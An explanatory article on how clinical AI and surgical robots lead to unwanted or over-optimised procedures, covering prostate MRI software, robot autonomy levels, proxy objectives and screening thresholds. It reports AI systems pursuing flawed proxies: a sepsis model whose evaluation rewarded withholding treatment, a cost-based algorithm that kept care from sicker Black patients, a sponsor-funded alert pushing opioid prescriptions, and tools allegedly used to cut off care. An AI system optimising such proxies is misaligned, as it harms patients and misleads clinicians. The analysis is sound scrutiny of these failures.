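# Preventing unwanted and over-optimised procedures in AI diagnosis and robotic surgery

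## How an AI output leads to a procedure

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that analyses a patient's scans, tissue samples or records and gives a clinician a result to act on, such as a marked area on an image, a risk score or a recommended treatment. A surgical robot is a computer-controlled machine that positions or moves instruments in a patient's body, usually under a surgeon's direct control. Hospitals now use both for the same patient, and a result from the software can lead to a robotic operation weeks later. That operation can be wrong for the patient in two ways.

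An unwanted procedure is a test, treatment or operation that the patient did not consent to, or would have refused if properly informed. Suppose software marks a small area on a man's prostate scan, a biopsy finds a slow-growing cancer there, and his surgeon books an operation to remove the prostate without mentioning that he could have regular check-ups instead. He signs the consent form, but he would have chosen the check-ups if he had known about them, so the operation is unwanted.

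An over-optimised procedure is one chosen because it scores well on the measure a system was built or tuned for, even though it is not the best choice for the patient. Suppose a developer tunes prostate software to find as many cancers as possible, and it marks a tiny one in an 82-year-old man with severe heart failure. A biopsy confirms the cancer, which counts as a success on the developer's measure, but the man has had needles put into his prostate for a disease he would almost certainly not have lived long enough to notice.

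Both men are invented. An operation can be useless without being unauthorised, and vice versa. A patient may fully understand and agree to an operation that does not benefit him. A surgeon with permission to remove a prostate may also take out lymph nodes without the patient's consent. If a pathologist then finds cancer in them, the extra step helped, but the patient had still not authorised it. More accurate software would not have supplied the missing consent, and the useless operation would have stayed useless even with a better consent form.

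### One patient, from scan to operation

Suppose a 66-year-old man's blood test shows a raised level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that can rise because of cancer or for harmless reasons. His doctor offers a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan. He can decline it, or the doctor can suggest repeating the blood test first. Stopping is easy at this stage because nobody has yet told him that anything is wrong.

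After a patient has a prostate scan, AI software marks the areas that resemble cancer. It may grade them on PI-RADS, the five-point scale that radiologists use to report how suspicious a prostate scan looks. The software makes these marks unattended, but someone has already set the score at which a mark appears.

A radiologist then reads the scan and can dismiss the mark, which may send the man back to routine blood tests. *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* (2025) compared reading with and without AI, using 61 readers and 360 examinations. With AI, the readers caught more significant cancers and raised fewer false alarms. However, *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* (2026) describes the evidence on AI used alongside a reader as scarce, and most of the wider evidence on such tools as retrospective.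 AI assistance also carries a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it or against one's own evidence.

If the radiologist reports a suspicious area, a urologist discusses a biopsy with the man, in which needles remove small samples of the gland. The urologist can advise against it and the man can refuse. If he agrees, a pathologist examines the samples, and if they are benign, there is often no further procedure. A biopsy can also underestimate the tumour's grade. Among 488 men in the British ProtecT trial who had their prostates removed within a year of joining, 155 (32%) had a higher grade of tumour in the removed gland than in the biopsy (Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues, 2023).

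If the biopsy finds a low-risk cancer, the man has to choose between active monitoring, surgery and radiotherapy. This is probably the most consequential stopping point. The ProtecT trial randomly assigned 1,643 men with localised cancer to these options. After a median of 15 years, prostate cancer had killed 3.1% of the men in the monitoring group, 2.2% in the surgery group and 2.9% in the radiotherapy group, differences that chance could easily explain. But the cancer had spread in 9.4% of the monitoring group, compared with 4.7% of the surgery group and 5.0% of the radiotherapy group. Surgery can leave a man incontinent or impotent, so he has to weigh the risk of those harms now against a lower chance of spread later. By the end of follow-up, 61% of the men who started on monitoring had had surgery or radiotherapy, while 24% were alive and had needed no treatment for the cancer.

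The pressure to carry on grows with each result. *Overdiagnosis and overtesting* (Guppy, Tracy and Buchbinder, 2026) describes how one abnormal finding can set off a cascade of further and more invasive tests, and notes that many patients find it unacceptable to do nothing about a cancer.

If the man chooses surgery, the surgeon will quite likely use a robot. Medtronic (2026), which makes surgical robots, says about 80% of urologic abdominal operations in the United States use one. The figure comes from its announcement of the first commercial American operation with its Hugo system, a prostate removal at the Cleveland Clinic. The man can withdraw until the anaesthetic takes effect. After that, the surgical team must decide whether to pause, change the method or abandon the operation.

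### What a flag is worth

Three measures describe how reliable an AI's mark on a scan is. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, which is what a patient whose scan is marked wants to know.

*Artificial intelligence in prostate MRI*, published in July 2026, compares licensed software with routine radiologist readings and gives real values for all three. It covered 959 men, of whom 830 had clinically significant cancer on tissue examination. With a PI-RADS score of 3 or more counted as a flag, the software had a sensitivity of 91.3%, so it flagged about 758 of the 830 and missed about 72. Its specificity was 37.2%, so it cleared about 48 of the 129 men without significant cancer and flagged about 81. In total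 it flagged about 839 men, of whom 90.3% had significant cancer (the positive predictive value). The radiologists missed fewer cancers (sensitivity 96.0%) but cleared fewer men without significant cancer (specificity 20.9%), and their positive predictive value was 88.7%.

The positive predictive value of 90% is high mostly because cancer was so common among the men in the study. A test that flagged every man would have scored 86.5%. If the same software were used on 1,000 men of whom 300 have significant cancer, and we assume, generously, that its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, it would flag about 274 men with the disease and about 440 without it. Its positive predictive value would fall to 38%. The same mark on the same kind of scan can therefore mean that cancer is very likely in one clinic but less likely than not in another.

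Products also differ in how readily they mark areas as suspicious. A separate March 2026 study with the same main title, *Artificial Intelligence in Prostate MRI*, compared a program with one experienced radiologist and found that they performed similarly overall, although the program marked more suspicious areas. Whoever reads the scan has to dismiss or pursue each additional mark.

### False positives, overdiagnosis and overtreatment

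A false positive is a flag on a person who does not have the disease, like the 81 men above. A biopsy will usually reveal the error, but the person has to undergo the biopsy first.

Overdiagnosis is the correct detection of a disease that would never have harmed the patient. Guppy and colleagues stress that it is not a wrong diagnosis, and they list more sensitive tests among its causes. A biopsy cannot reveal overdiagnosis because the cancer is present, so a study that checks AI software against biopsy results will count an overdiagnosed cancer as a success. Researchers reduce the problem by counting only "clinically significant" cancers, but they cannot remove it, because judging significance under the microscope means predicting whether a cancer will cause harm, and some of those predictions will be wrong.

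Doctors can almost never tell which individual patients have an overdiagnosed cancer, but they can estimate how common overdiagnosis is in a population. Guppy and colleagues cite an estimate that 18–24% of all cancers in Australia are overdiagnosed. The charity Prostate Cancer UK (2025) says it is misleading to treat every low-grade prostate cancer as overdiagnosed, because a small percentage do progress. The ProtecT results support this, since 53 of the 104 men whose cancer spread had been in the lowest grade group at diagnosis.

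Overtreatment is treatment whose expected harm to the patient exceeds its expected benefit. It often follows overdiagnosis, but not when a harmless cancer is only monitored. A man with a dangerous cancer can also be overtreated if he is too frail for the operation he receives. The National Prostate Cancer Audit (NPCA, 2025) found that 7% of men with low-risk localised disease had radical treatment in England, down from 8% the year before, and 7% in Wales, down from 11%. Prostate Cancer UK describes the earlier figures as "potential overtreatment". The word "potential" is needed because some of those men may have understood the odds and preferred surgery to years of waiting, and how much a man dreads waiting affects whether an operation is worth its harms to him. The figures describe prostate care in general and do not isolate any effect of AI.

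### How much the robot does by itself

So far, the robot in the example has only followed the surgeon's hand movements, but some robots have more autonomy. *Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017) proposed the six-level scale that is still the usual reference for grading how much of a task a robot plans and performs itself.

| Level | The robot's part | The human's part | Example |
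|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Follows commands | Controls every movement | A teleoperated robot that scales down the surgeon's hand movements |
| 1, robot assistance | Guides or restrains movement | Keeps continuous control | A robot with "virtual fixtures", software limits on where an instrument can go |
| 2, task autonomy | Performs one task after a human starts it | Starts the task, watches, intervenes if needed | An experimental robot that sews along a line that the surgeon has indicated |
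| 3, conditional autonomy | Proposes a plan and carries it out | Selects or approves the plan | TSolution One, which plans and mills bone for a knee or hip implant |
| 4, high autonomy | Makes medical decisions | Supervises | None in the American count below; Yang and colleagues imagine a "robotic resident" under a senior surgeon |
| 5, full autonomy | Performs an entire operation | None needed | None; Yang and colleagues place the "robotic surgeon" in science fiction |

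News coverage can blur these distinctions. Curl (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough*, reported on machines whose movements surgeons controlled remotely, which is level 0 on this scale.

In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) searched US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) databases up to December 2023 to find out which levels had reached the market. They screened 37,981 records and identified 49 surgical robots. Of these, 42 (86%) were at level 1, four (8%) at level 2 and three (6%) at level 3. None was higher. Lee and colleagues changed the scale by reserving level 0 for operations without robotic equipment and moving teleoperated robots up to level 1, so many of the 42 would be at level 0 on the original scale.

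The three level 3 devices are TSolution One and two other robots. One is for hair transplants, and the other proposes a plan for a prostate biopsy and positions the needle guide. The robot used for the biopsy of the man in the example could therefore be more autonomous than the one used for his operation. The AquaBeam, a level 2 device, removes prostate tissue with a water jet once the treatment map is complete.

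Little of this autonomy comes from machine learning. Only two of the 49 robots had machine-learning features in their FDA submissions, for tasks such as camera control and measurement, though manufacturers advertised such features for three more. At the time of the count, AI therefore had far more opportunity to cause a needless operation through the scan and the advice than through the robot's movements.

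Only one researcher screened the devices for the count, and moving a single robot to another level changes a share by two percentage points, which matters when the upper levels contain so few devices. The finding that no robot is above level 3 also depends on how the levels are defined. *Surgery 4.0* (2026) puts robotic bone milling at level 4 because the machine cuts by itself under supervision, while Lee and colleagues keep it at level 3 because the surgeon can revise the plan and has to approve it. *Surgery 4.0* also puts laser eye surgery at level 4 and likens robotic radiosurgery to it, but Lee and colleagues excluded radiation robots because they make no incision.

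The total has certainly grown. Alexander (2025), in *CMR, Medtronic secure FDA nod for robotic surgical systems*, reported clearances for robots from two more manufacturers. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) lists both companies' systems among platforms that still depend on direct clinician control. Reviewers still rely on the 49-robot figure, as in *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (August 2026).

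### Who decides what

The manufacturer decides what the software looks for, which data it learns from, what default score triggers a flag and which movements a robot can make on its own. It also states the intended use, meaning the purpose, patients and users for which it seeks authorisation. The regulator decides whether the product may be sold for that use, but as Yang and colleagues point out, the FDA regulates devices and leaves the practice of medicine to the profession. The hospital decides whether to buy the system, which patients it will cover, who sees the output and what training they need first. The clinician decides whether to believe the output, what to recommend and, with a robot at level 2 or 3, whether to let the automated step begin. Lee and colleagues observe that current clearances rely heavily on this last check, and they doubt it will be enough for more autonomous machines.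 The patient decides whether to accept each test and treatment, even if everyone else has approved it.

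## Choosing what the system should optimise

The objective of a clinical AI system is the quantity that its developer trains or tunes it to maximise or minimise. For the prostate software in the earlier example, the objective might be the number of cancers it marks that a biopsy confirms. But a man has his prostate scanned to live longer or better, and confirming a cancer only sometimes helps him do that. The number of confirmed cancers is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome that matters. Developers rely on proxies because the real outcomes take longer to measure. A biopsy result takes days, while the ProtecT researchers followed men for 15 years to find out who died.

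A hospital can write down a system's objective by answering four questions. What outcome matters to the patient? What proxy does the system use? Who gains if the proxy rises? Which harms does the proxy omit? The table gives the answers for the prostate software and for three systems that failed, or may have failed, in different ways.

| System | Outcome that matters | Proxy | Who gains if the proxy rises | Harms the proxy omits |
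|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate scan software | A longer or better life | Cancers that a biopsy confirms | The developer, and clinics that earn money from biopsies | Overdiagnosis, side effects of treatment |
| Care-management algorithm | Better health for the sickest patients | Accurate prediction of next year's medical spending | The developer, and health systems trying to control costs | Untreated illness in people who receive little care |
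| Sepsis treatment system | Survival in good health | Being alive after 90 days | Mostly the patient | Lasting organ damage, side effects that do not kill |
| Pain alert in a records system | Pain relief without addiction | Opioid prescriptions | The drug maker and the software vendor | Addiction, overdose |

Analysts can check whether patients with the same score are equally ill. They can also run an obviously bad treatment plan through the scoring method and see whether it gets a bad score. A buyer can ask who paid for the software's rules.

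### What happens when a harm is missing

Suppose a patient has to choose between two treatments. Option A succeeds in 95% of patients and causes a lasting side effect in 40%. Option B succeeds in 90% and causes the side effect in 5%. A system scored on success alone recommends A to everyone.

To include the side effect, count a success as 1 and let w be how much the side effect matters to this patient on the same scale. If w is 0.5, the patient considers the side effect half as bad as a success is good. The expected value of each option is then:

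- Option A: 0.95 − 0.40w
- Option B: 0.90 − 0.05w

A is better only when 0.05 is greater than 0.35w, which means w is below 1/7, or about 0.14. Among 100 patients, A produces five more successes than B and 35 more lasting side effects, or seven more side effects for each extra success. A is better for a patient with a w of 0.1 (0.91 against 0.895), and B is better for a patient with a w of 0.5 (0.875 against 0.75). Scoring on success alone sets w to zero for every patient.

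If the system used an average w of 0.3 for every patient, it would recommend B even to those who would accept almost any side effect for a slightly better chance of success. Errors in the percentages would also move the break-even point. If A actually succeeds in 93% of patients, the break-even point falls from 0.14 to about 0.09, and the best choice changes for patients whose w lies between those values. The calculation also assumes that the side effect is equally bad whether or not the treatment works, which some patients would dispute. Clinicians can only learn a patient's w by asking, which is part of obtaining consent.

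### Cost in place of illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give very ill patients extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to pick patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) used the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at an academic hospital to examine one widely used product.

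The health systems assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most from the programme. To measure need, the developer chose the patient's total medical spending in the following year, which insurers already record. The software learned to predict that spending from past insurance claims, without information on race. It predicted spending well, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same spending.

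But spending measures the care people receive, and Black patients received less care for the same illnesses. They cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, and to worse relationships between Black patients and the health system. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the software automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. When the researchers simulated a fairer list by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the gap closed, the Black share of the list rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

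This software would have passed an ordinary accuracy check because it predicted spending correctly. The fault appeared only when the researchers compared the health of people with equal scores. They then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted, and looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| What the model predicted | Share of all spending in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
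|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those the model selected. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a health system that runs the programme partly to save money.

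Doctors had some opportunity to correct the software, since they could consider anyone above the 55th percentile for the programme, but they corrected very little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each score band, a difference that chance could explain. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised their share to 29.2%.

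In this case the proxy kept help from people who needed it. A proxy based on spending can also lead to too much care, because a patient who has already had many procedures will have high costs and so appear to need more care.

### Survival as a reward in sepsis

Sepsis is life-threatening organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and, if blood pressure stays low, vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020) describes the right balance between the two as still open to debate. In 2018 a team based mainly at Imperial College London published the AI Clinician, a research system that recommends doses of both.

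The AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning, in which software searches for the policy (a rule that picks an action in each situation) that earns the most reward. The developers divided intensive care records into four-hour blocks and sorted the blocks into 750 patient states. They grouped doses into 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. From the records, they estimated how likely a patient was to move from each state to any other after each combination. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient had died. A policy under which 40% of patients die therefore scores roughly 20, and one under which 30% die scores roughly 40.

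The developers could not safely try the policy on patients, so they estimated its score from past cases with a method called weighted importance sampling. For each past patient, the method compares what the doctors did with what the new policy would have done. At each step it divides the new policy's probability of choosing the dose that the patient received by the doctors' probability of choosing it, and it multiplies these ratios together to get the patient's weight. The policy's score is the weighted average of the rewards:

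score = sum of (weight × reward) ÷ sum of weights

A patient has a weight of zero if their doctors did something that the new policy would never do. On a second set of records, covering 79,073 admissions, the AI Clinician's policy scored 84.5 and the doctors' policy scored 56.9. Taken literally, a score of 84.5 would mean that roughly 8% of patients would die under that policy, about half the 16.4% who actually died in hospital.

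The developers of the AI Clinician built 500 versions of the model. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed from the published results that in most versions, a policy of giving no drugs to anyone scored higher than the doctors did.

For example, suppose 500 mildly ill patients receive no drugs and 5% of them die, while 500 severely ill patients all receive drugs and 40% of them die. Overall, 22.5% die, so the doctors score 55. A no-drug policy would not have given the severely ill patients the drugs they received, so those patients have a weight of zero when the policy is scored. Only the mildly ill count, and the policy scores 90. Leaving the severely ill untreated could kill many of them, but the score does not reflect this because all the severely ill patients in the data were treated.

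In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), the developers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, agreed that the no-drug score was misleading for this reason, but denied that the same problem had inflated their system's score. They argued that the system would otherwise have mostly recommended no drugs, whereas it recommended higher doses of vasopressors than doctors gave.

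That reply answers the narrow charge well, but it does not make the score reliable. As Jeter and colleagues argue, when a policy departs from the doctors' choices in the hardest cases, the deaths in those cases do not count against it, whichever drug it prefers. The evidence could also be thin. According to the reply, in 237 of the 750 states, no more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched the recommended one. The developers had also used the score to choose the best of their 500 models, which favours any model that the scoring method happens to overrate. Komorowski and colleagues saw no sign that their policy favoured healthier patients, but they accepted that judging a policy from past records is very difficult.

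Jeter and colleagues also built their own version of the system from the records of 5,366 patients. In one case, their model recommended no treatment while the patient's blood pressure stayed below the usual target for hours. This is weaker evidence because it concerns one patient and a different model. Komorowski and colleagues also point out that the patient's own doctors had also tolerated a very low pressure for more than ten hours.

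The two groups also disagreed about the reward. Jeter and colleagues wanted to reward the system for keeping blood pressure at a healthy level, since that is what the drugs do in the short term. Komorowski and colleagues replied that blood pressure is only a stand-in for recovery, and that in some trials improving such short-term measures had led to more deaths. Komorowski and colleagues have the better argument on this point, because survival is much closer to what patients want than blood pressure is. Their reward still leaves out a great deal, since the system earns the same +100 whether a patient recovers fully or survives with permanent kidney damage.

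These faults in the AI Clinician did not harm anyone. Komorowski and colleagues called it a proof of concept that was nowhere near ready to recommend doses to patients. But *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to the system's advice, observes that newer sepsis models rely on the same family of evaluation methods, so reliable comparisons are still lacking.

### An alert that a drug maker paid for

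Practice Fusion made electronic health records software that used alerts to give doctors information or recommendations about a patient's care, a form of clinical decision support. According to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* (2020), the company asked an opioid manufacturer for nearly $1 million to create a pain alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The manufacturer's marketing department funded the payment and helped design the alert. Practice Fusion had promoted the alert to the manufacturer as a good return on investment.

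The alerts began in 2016, and prosecutors described them as inconsistent with the opioid guidelines of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2020). Doctors using the software had no reason to think that a marketing department had helped to write its advice. MedCity News' *Practice Fusion allegedly weaponized EHRs in kickback scheme* cites court documents that put the number of alerts at more than 230 million between 2016 and 2019. The number of extra prescriptions the alerts caused is much less clear. The Department of Justice says doctors wrote "numerous prescriptions" after seeing sponsored alerts, but they would have written some of those anyway.

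Practice Fusion admitted taking kickbacks from the opioid company and agreed to pay over $26 million in criminal fines and forfeiture. It also paid about $118.6 million to settle civil claims, including claims about thirteen other sponsored alert arrangements. The civil claims remain allegations, but they include the most detailed account of how sponsors shaped the alerts. According to these claims, drug companies helped choose the guidelines behind an alert and the criteria that triggered it, and sometimes drafted its wording.

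Here the goal itself was wrong, whereas the care-management developer had chosen a poor stand-in for a reasonable goal. More accurate software would have made matters worse, because it would have better identified the moments when a doctor could be persuaded to prescribe.

### Insurers and the opposite error

An insurer saves money when it refuses to pay for treatment, so software that serves the insurer's finances is likely to err by withholding care. The best-known American dispute concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It estimates how long a patient will need nursing or rehabilitation after leaving hospital by comparing them with past patients. In November 2023, patients' families sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota, alleging that the insurer used these estimates to stop paying for care that doctors considered necessary, and that it lost most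 of the appeals. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. Even if the families are right about the appeals, patients probably appeal the weakest refusals most often, so the share of appeals lost would overstate how often the tool is wrong.

In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the claims for breach of contract and bad faith continue, since the insurer had told members in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions. He did not decide whether the software had wrongly cut off anyone's care.

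The families' policies were Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run with Medicare's money. Since January 2024, federal rules have required these plans to judge medical necessity on each patient's circumstances, including medical history and the treating doctor's recommendations. A physician or another professional with relevant expertise must review a refusal before the plan issues it. In February 2024 guidance, Medicare's administrators explained that a plan may use an algorithm to help with a decision, but may not end a patient's nursing care based only on a predicted length of stay.

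California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, places similar requirements on state-regulated health plans and insurers. Only a physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and software used in the review may not rely solely on data about groups of patients. These rules help only if the reviewer is willing to disagree with the software, but the doctors in the care-management programme rarely changed the overall result.

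Medicare is using AI to try to reduce overtreatment through its WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) model, which began in six states in January 2026 and is due to run until the end of 2031. Private companies use AI, together with clinicians, to review requests for certain services in traditional Medicare, including knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis and implanted nerve stimulators. A clinician must make any decision to refuse. The companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves when they prevent unnecessary care, so they gain from each refusal that stands. They are therefore rewarded for spending avoided, a proxy that omits the harm to a patient who needed the operation. WISeR could repeat the insurers' error even if it prevents useless procedures.

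### What the remedies cost

Among these cases, measuring several outcomes has the strongest support. The manufacturer of the care-management algorithm repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with Obermeyer and colleagues on a version that predicted a combination of cost and health. Among patients with equal scores, the excess of chronic conditions in Black patients fell by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758. However, somebody has to decide how much weight to give health relative to cost, and that decision is easy to hide inside a single score.

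The outcomes also have to be in the records. The Lown Institute's *How AI-powered cancer screening could impact overuse* quotes Obermeyer's advice to train software on what happens to patients over time instead of on doctors' judgements. For overdiagnosis, it describes proposals to use autopsy studies and trials in which doctors monitored cancers without treating them. Such data would suit the purpose far better than biopsy results, but they take years to collect. For sepsis, *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) combines factors linked to death with indicators from treatment guidelines. This gives the software more frequent feedback, but it may bring back the kind of short-term targets that the AI Clinician's developers distrusted.

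Another remedy is to penalise specific harms. Festor, Jia and colleagues tried this on the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022). They defined four dangerous decisions, such as giving the maximum dose of vasopressor to a patient with high blood pressure, and retrained the system with a 30-point penalty for each. Doctors had made these decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 points in the records. Retraining reduced the number of times the system recommended them only from 20,079 to 18,929. The policy's estimated score fell from 99.5 to 90, although the two figures are not fully comparable because the penalties changed the scoring.

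The researchers set the size of the penalty by trial and error, and nobody knows whether 30 points matches the harm to patients. Two of the four penalties also apply when the system withholds treatment from someone with low blood pressure. Doctors had often withheld treatment from such patients when they were less ill, possibly on purpose, so a penalty meant to make the system safer could lead it to treat people who would have been fine without it. Penalties also do nothing to prevent harms that the developers did not think to list.

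Of these remedies, only weights that vary by patient solve the two-option example, because no single weight suits everyone. These weights take time to collect, and patients may find it hard to judge a side effect they have never had. They also make the system harder to test, since two identical scans can lead to different correct recommendations. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) proposes learning a sepsis system's objective from clinical notes. That could capture outcomes that a survival score misses, but clinicians' notes are a poor substitute for asking the patient how much a side effect would matter.

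A ban on sponsor influence would have stopped the Practice Fusion alert. The company's agreement with prosecutors still allows sponsored alerts if an independent organisation approves them first. A full ban would remove a source of income for software companies, so doctors or hospitals would probably have to pay more for the software. It could also exclude a drug maker's useful knowledge about its own product, unless the maker could submit evidence without paying for or designing the alert. It would not address other financial motives, including a hospital's income from operations and an insurer's savings from refusing them.

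## Setting the threshold for further tests and treatment

Most diagnostic AI gives each patient a score, and someone has to set the action threshold, the score or probability above which the patient is given a further test or treatment. A lower threshold finds more disease but also sends more healthy people for tests. Two clinics using the same software on similar patients can therefore do very different numbers of biopsies if their thresholds differ.

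### Two settings of the same software

Suppose a screening programme tests 10,000 people, of whom 60 have cancer. Its software can run at setting A or at setting B, which has a lower threshold.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 90% |
| Specificity | 95% | 92% |
| Cancers found, out of 60 | 51 | 54 |
| False alarms among 9,940 people without cancer | 497 | About 795 |
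| Share of flagged people who have cancer | 9.3% | 6.4% |

B's sensitivity is five percentage points higher, so it finds three more cancers among the 60 people who have the disease. Its specificity is three points lower, so it causes about 298 more false alarms among the 9,940 who don't. That is about 99 more false alarms for each extra cancer found, because so few of the people have cancer.

Some of the extra cancers may also be overdiagnosed. If one in five would never have caused harm, only 2.4 of the three are worth finding, with about 124 false alarms for each. One in five is an assumption, and published estimates for breast screening vary widely. A team led by Mark Ryser at Duke University estimated that about 15% of the cancers found by screening are overdiagnosed, according to Allegretto's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis not as prevalent as thought*. A British team led by Oleg Blyuss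 estimated 3.7%, according to Allegretto's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a range from about 10% to more than 50%, depending on the estimation method.

B would produce about 103 false alarms for each cancer worth finding if 3.7% of the cancers it finds are harmless, and about 199 if 50% are. These percentages are averages over all the cancers that screening finds, and the cancers that a lower threshold adds could include a larger share of harmless ones.

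### Weighing false alarms against cancers

Whether 99 false alarms are too many for one cancer depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Statisticians build that judgement into a measure called net benefit:

net benefit = TP/N − FP/N × p/(1 − p)

N is the number of people screened, TP (true positives) is the number with cancer whom the software flags, and FP (false positives) is the number without cancer whom it flags. p is the lowest risk at which one would act. If a woman would accept a biopsy at a 2% chance of cancer but not at a lower one, her p is 2%.

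The fraction p/(1 − p) follows from that definition. At a risk of exactly p, acting and waiting are equally good, so the chance of cancer times the benefit of finding it must equal the chance of no cancer times the harm of a needless test:

p × benefit = (1 − p) × harm

Dividing shows that the harm of one false alarm is p/(1 − p) times the benefit of one cancer found. When p is 1%, the fraction is 1/99, so 99 false alarms cancel out one cancer. That is almost exactly the price of moving from A to B, and the two settings tie:

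- Setting A: 51/10,000 − 497/10,000 × 0.01/0.99 = 0.0046
- Setting B: 54/10,000 − 795/10,000 × 0.01/0.99 = 0.0046

A net benefit of 0.0046 is equivalent to finding 46 cancers among 10,000 people with no false alarms. At other values of p, one setting is better.

| Risk at which one would just act (p) | Net benefit of A, in cancers per 10,000 people | Net benefit of B, in cancers per 10,000 people |
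|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 48.5 | 50.0 |
| 1% | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| 2% | 40.9 | 37.8 |

The right p depends on the next step. Most people would probably accept a second scan at a lower risk than a needle biopsy, and a biopsy at a lower risk than an operation. Breast radiologists already use such a threshold. Under BI-RADS, their standard reporting scale, a finding with at most a 2% chance of being cancer usually leads to another scan after a few months, while a higher chance can lead to a biopsy. If the software's flag led straight to a biopsy, a p of 2% would favour setting A. If it led only to another scan, a programme could defend a lower p and choose B.

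Like other measures based on biopsy results, net benefit counts overdiagnosed cancers as successes unless the analyst removes them. If one in five of B's extra cancers is harmless, the threshold for a tie falls from 1% to about 0.8%. This still overstates B's benefit, because people with an overdiagnosed cancer often have surgery, which is much worse than a false alarm.

### Mammography in Sweden

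European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial compared that practice with AI-supported reading. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one or the other between April 2021 and December 2022 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored up to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For roughly the top 1% of scores, the radiologists were instructed to recall the woman for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

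| Result in each group of about 53,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among them | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Invasive cancers | 270 | 217 |
| In situ cancers | 68 | 45 |

AI support detected 76 more cancers with only seven more false alarms. At the example's rate of 99 false alarms per cancer, it would have added about 7,500. The example lowers only the threshold, whereas MASAI changed the whole reading process and left recall decisions to radiologists. They recalled only 38.9% of the women in the software's highest band, despite the instructions. In effect, the action threshold was the radiologist's judgement, informed by the software's score.

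More sensitive screening usually causes more false alarms than it did in MASAI. In a Japanese trial cited by Wang and colleagues, adding ultrasound to mammography found about two more cancers per 1,000 women and caused 37 more false-positive recalls per 1,000. MASAI's result may depend on its setting. Swedish radiologists recall about 2% of women, while American radiologists recall 10–12% and might follow up more of the software's marks. MASAI's false-alarm figure is also uncertain, since the data are compatible with anything from 9% fewer false alarms to 11% more.

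Some of the 76 extra cancers were clearly worth finding. They included 21 invasive cancers of the molecular types with a poorer outlook, ten of them triple-negative, a type that often grows fast. They also included 12 high-grade in situ cancers, which have not yet spread into surrounding tissue but are likely to.

The value of others is less certain. Of the 53 extra invasive cancers, 33 were grade I, the least aggressive grade and the only invasive grade with an increase too large to put down to chance. Hernström and colleagues stress that AI support did not increase the number of low-grade in situ cancers, and acknowledge that nine extra intermediate-grade in situ cancers could add to overdiagnosis. They pay much less attention to the grade I invasive cancers, which could also add to overdiagnosis.

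*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the trial's final results in January 2026. Interval cancers are those found after a clear mammogram and before the next one, or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The trial was designed to test whether AI raised this rate by more than 20%, and the results ruled that out.

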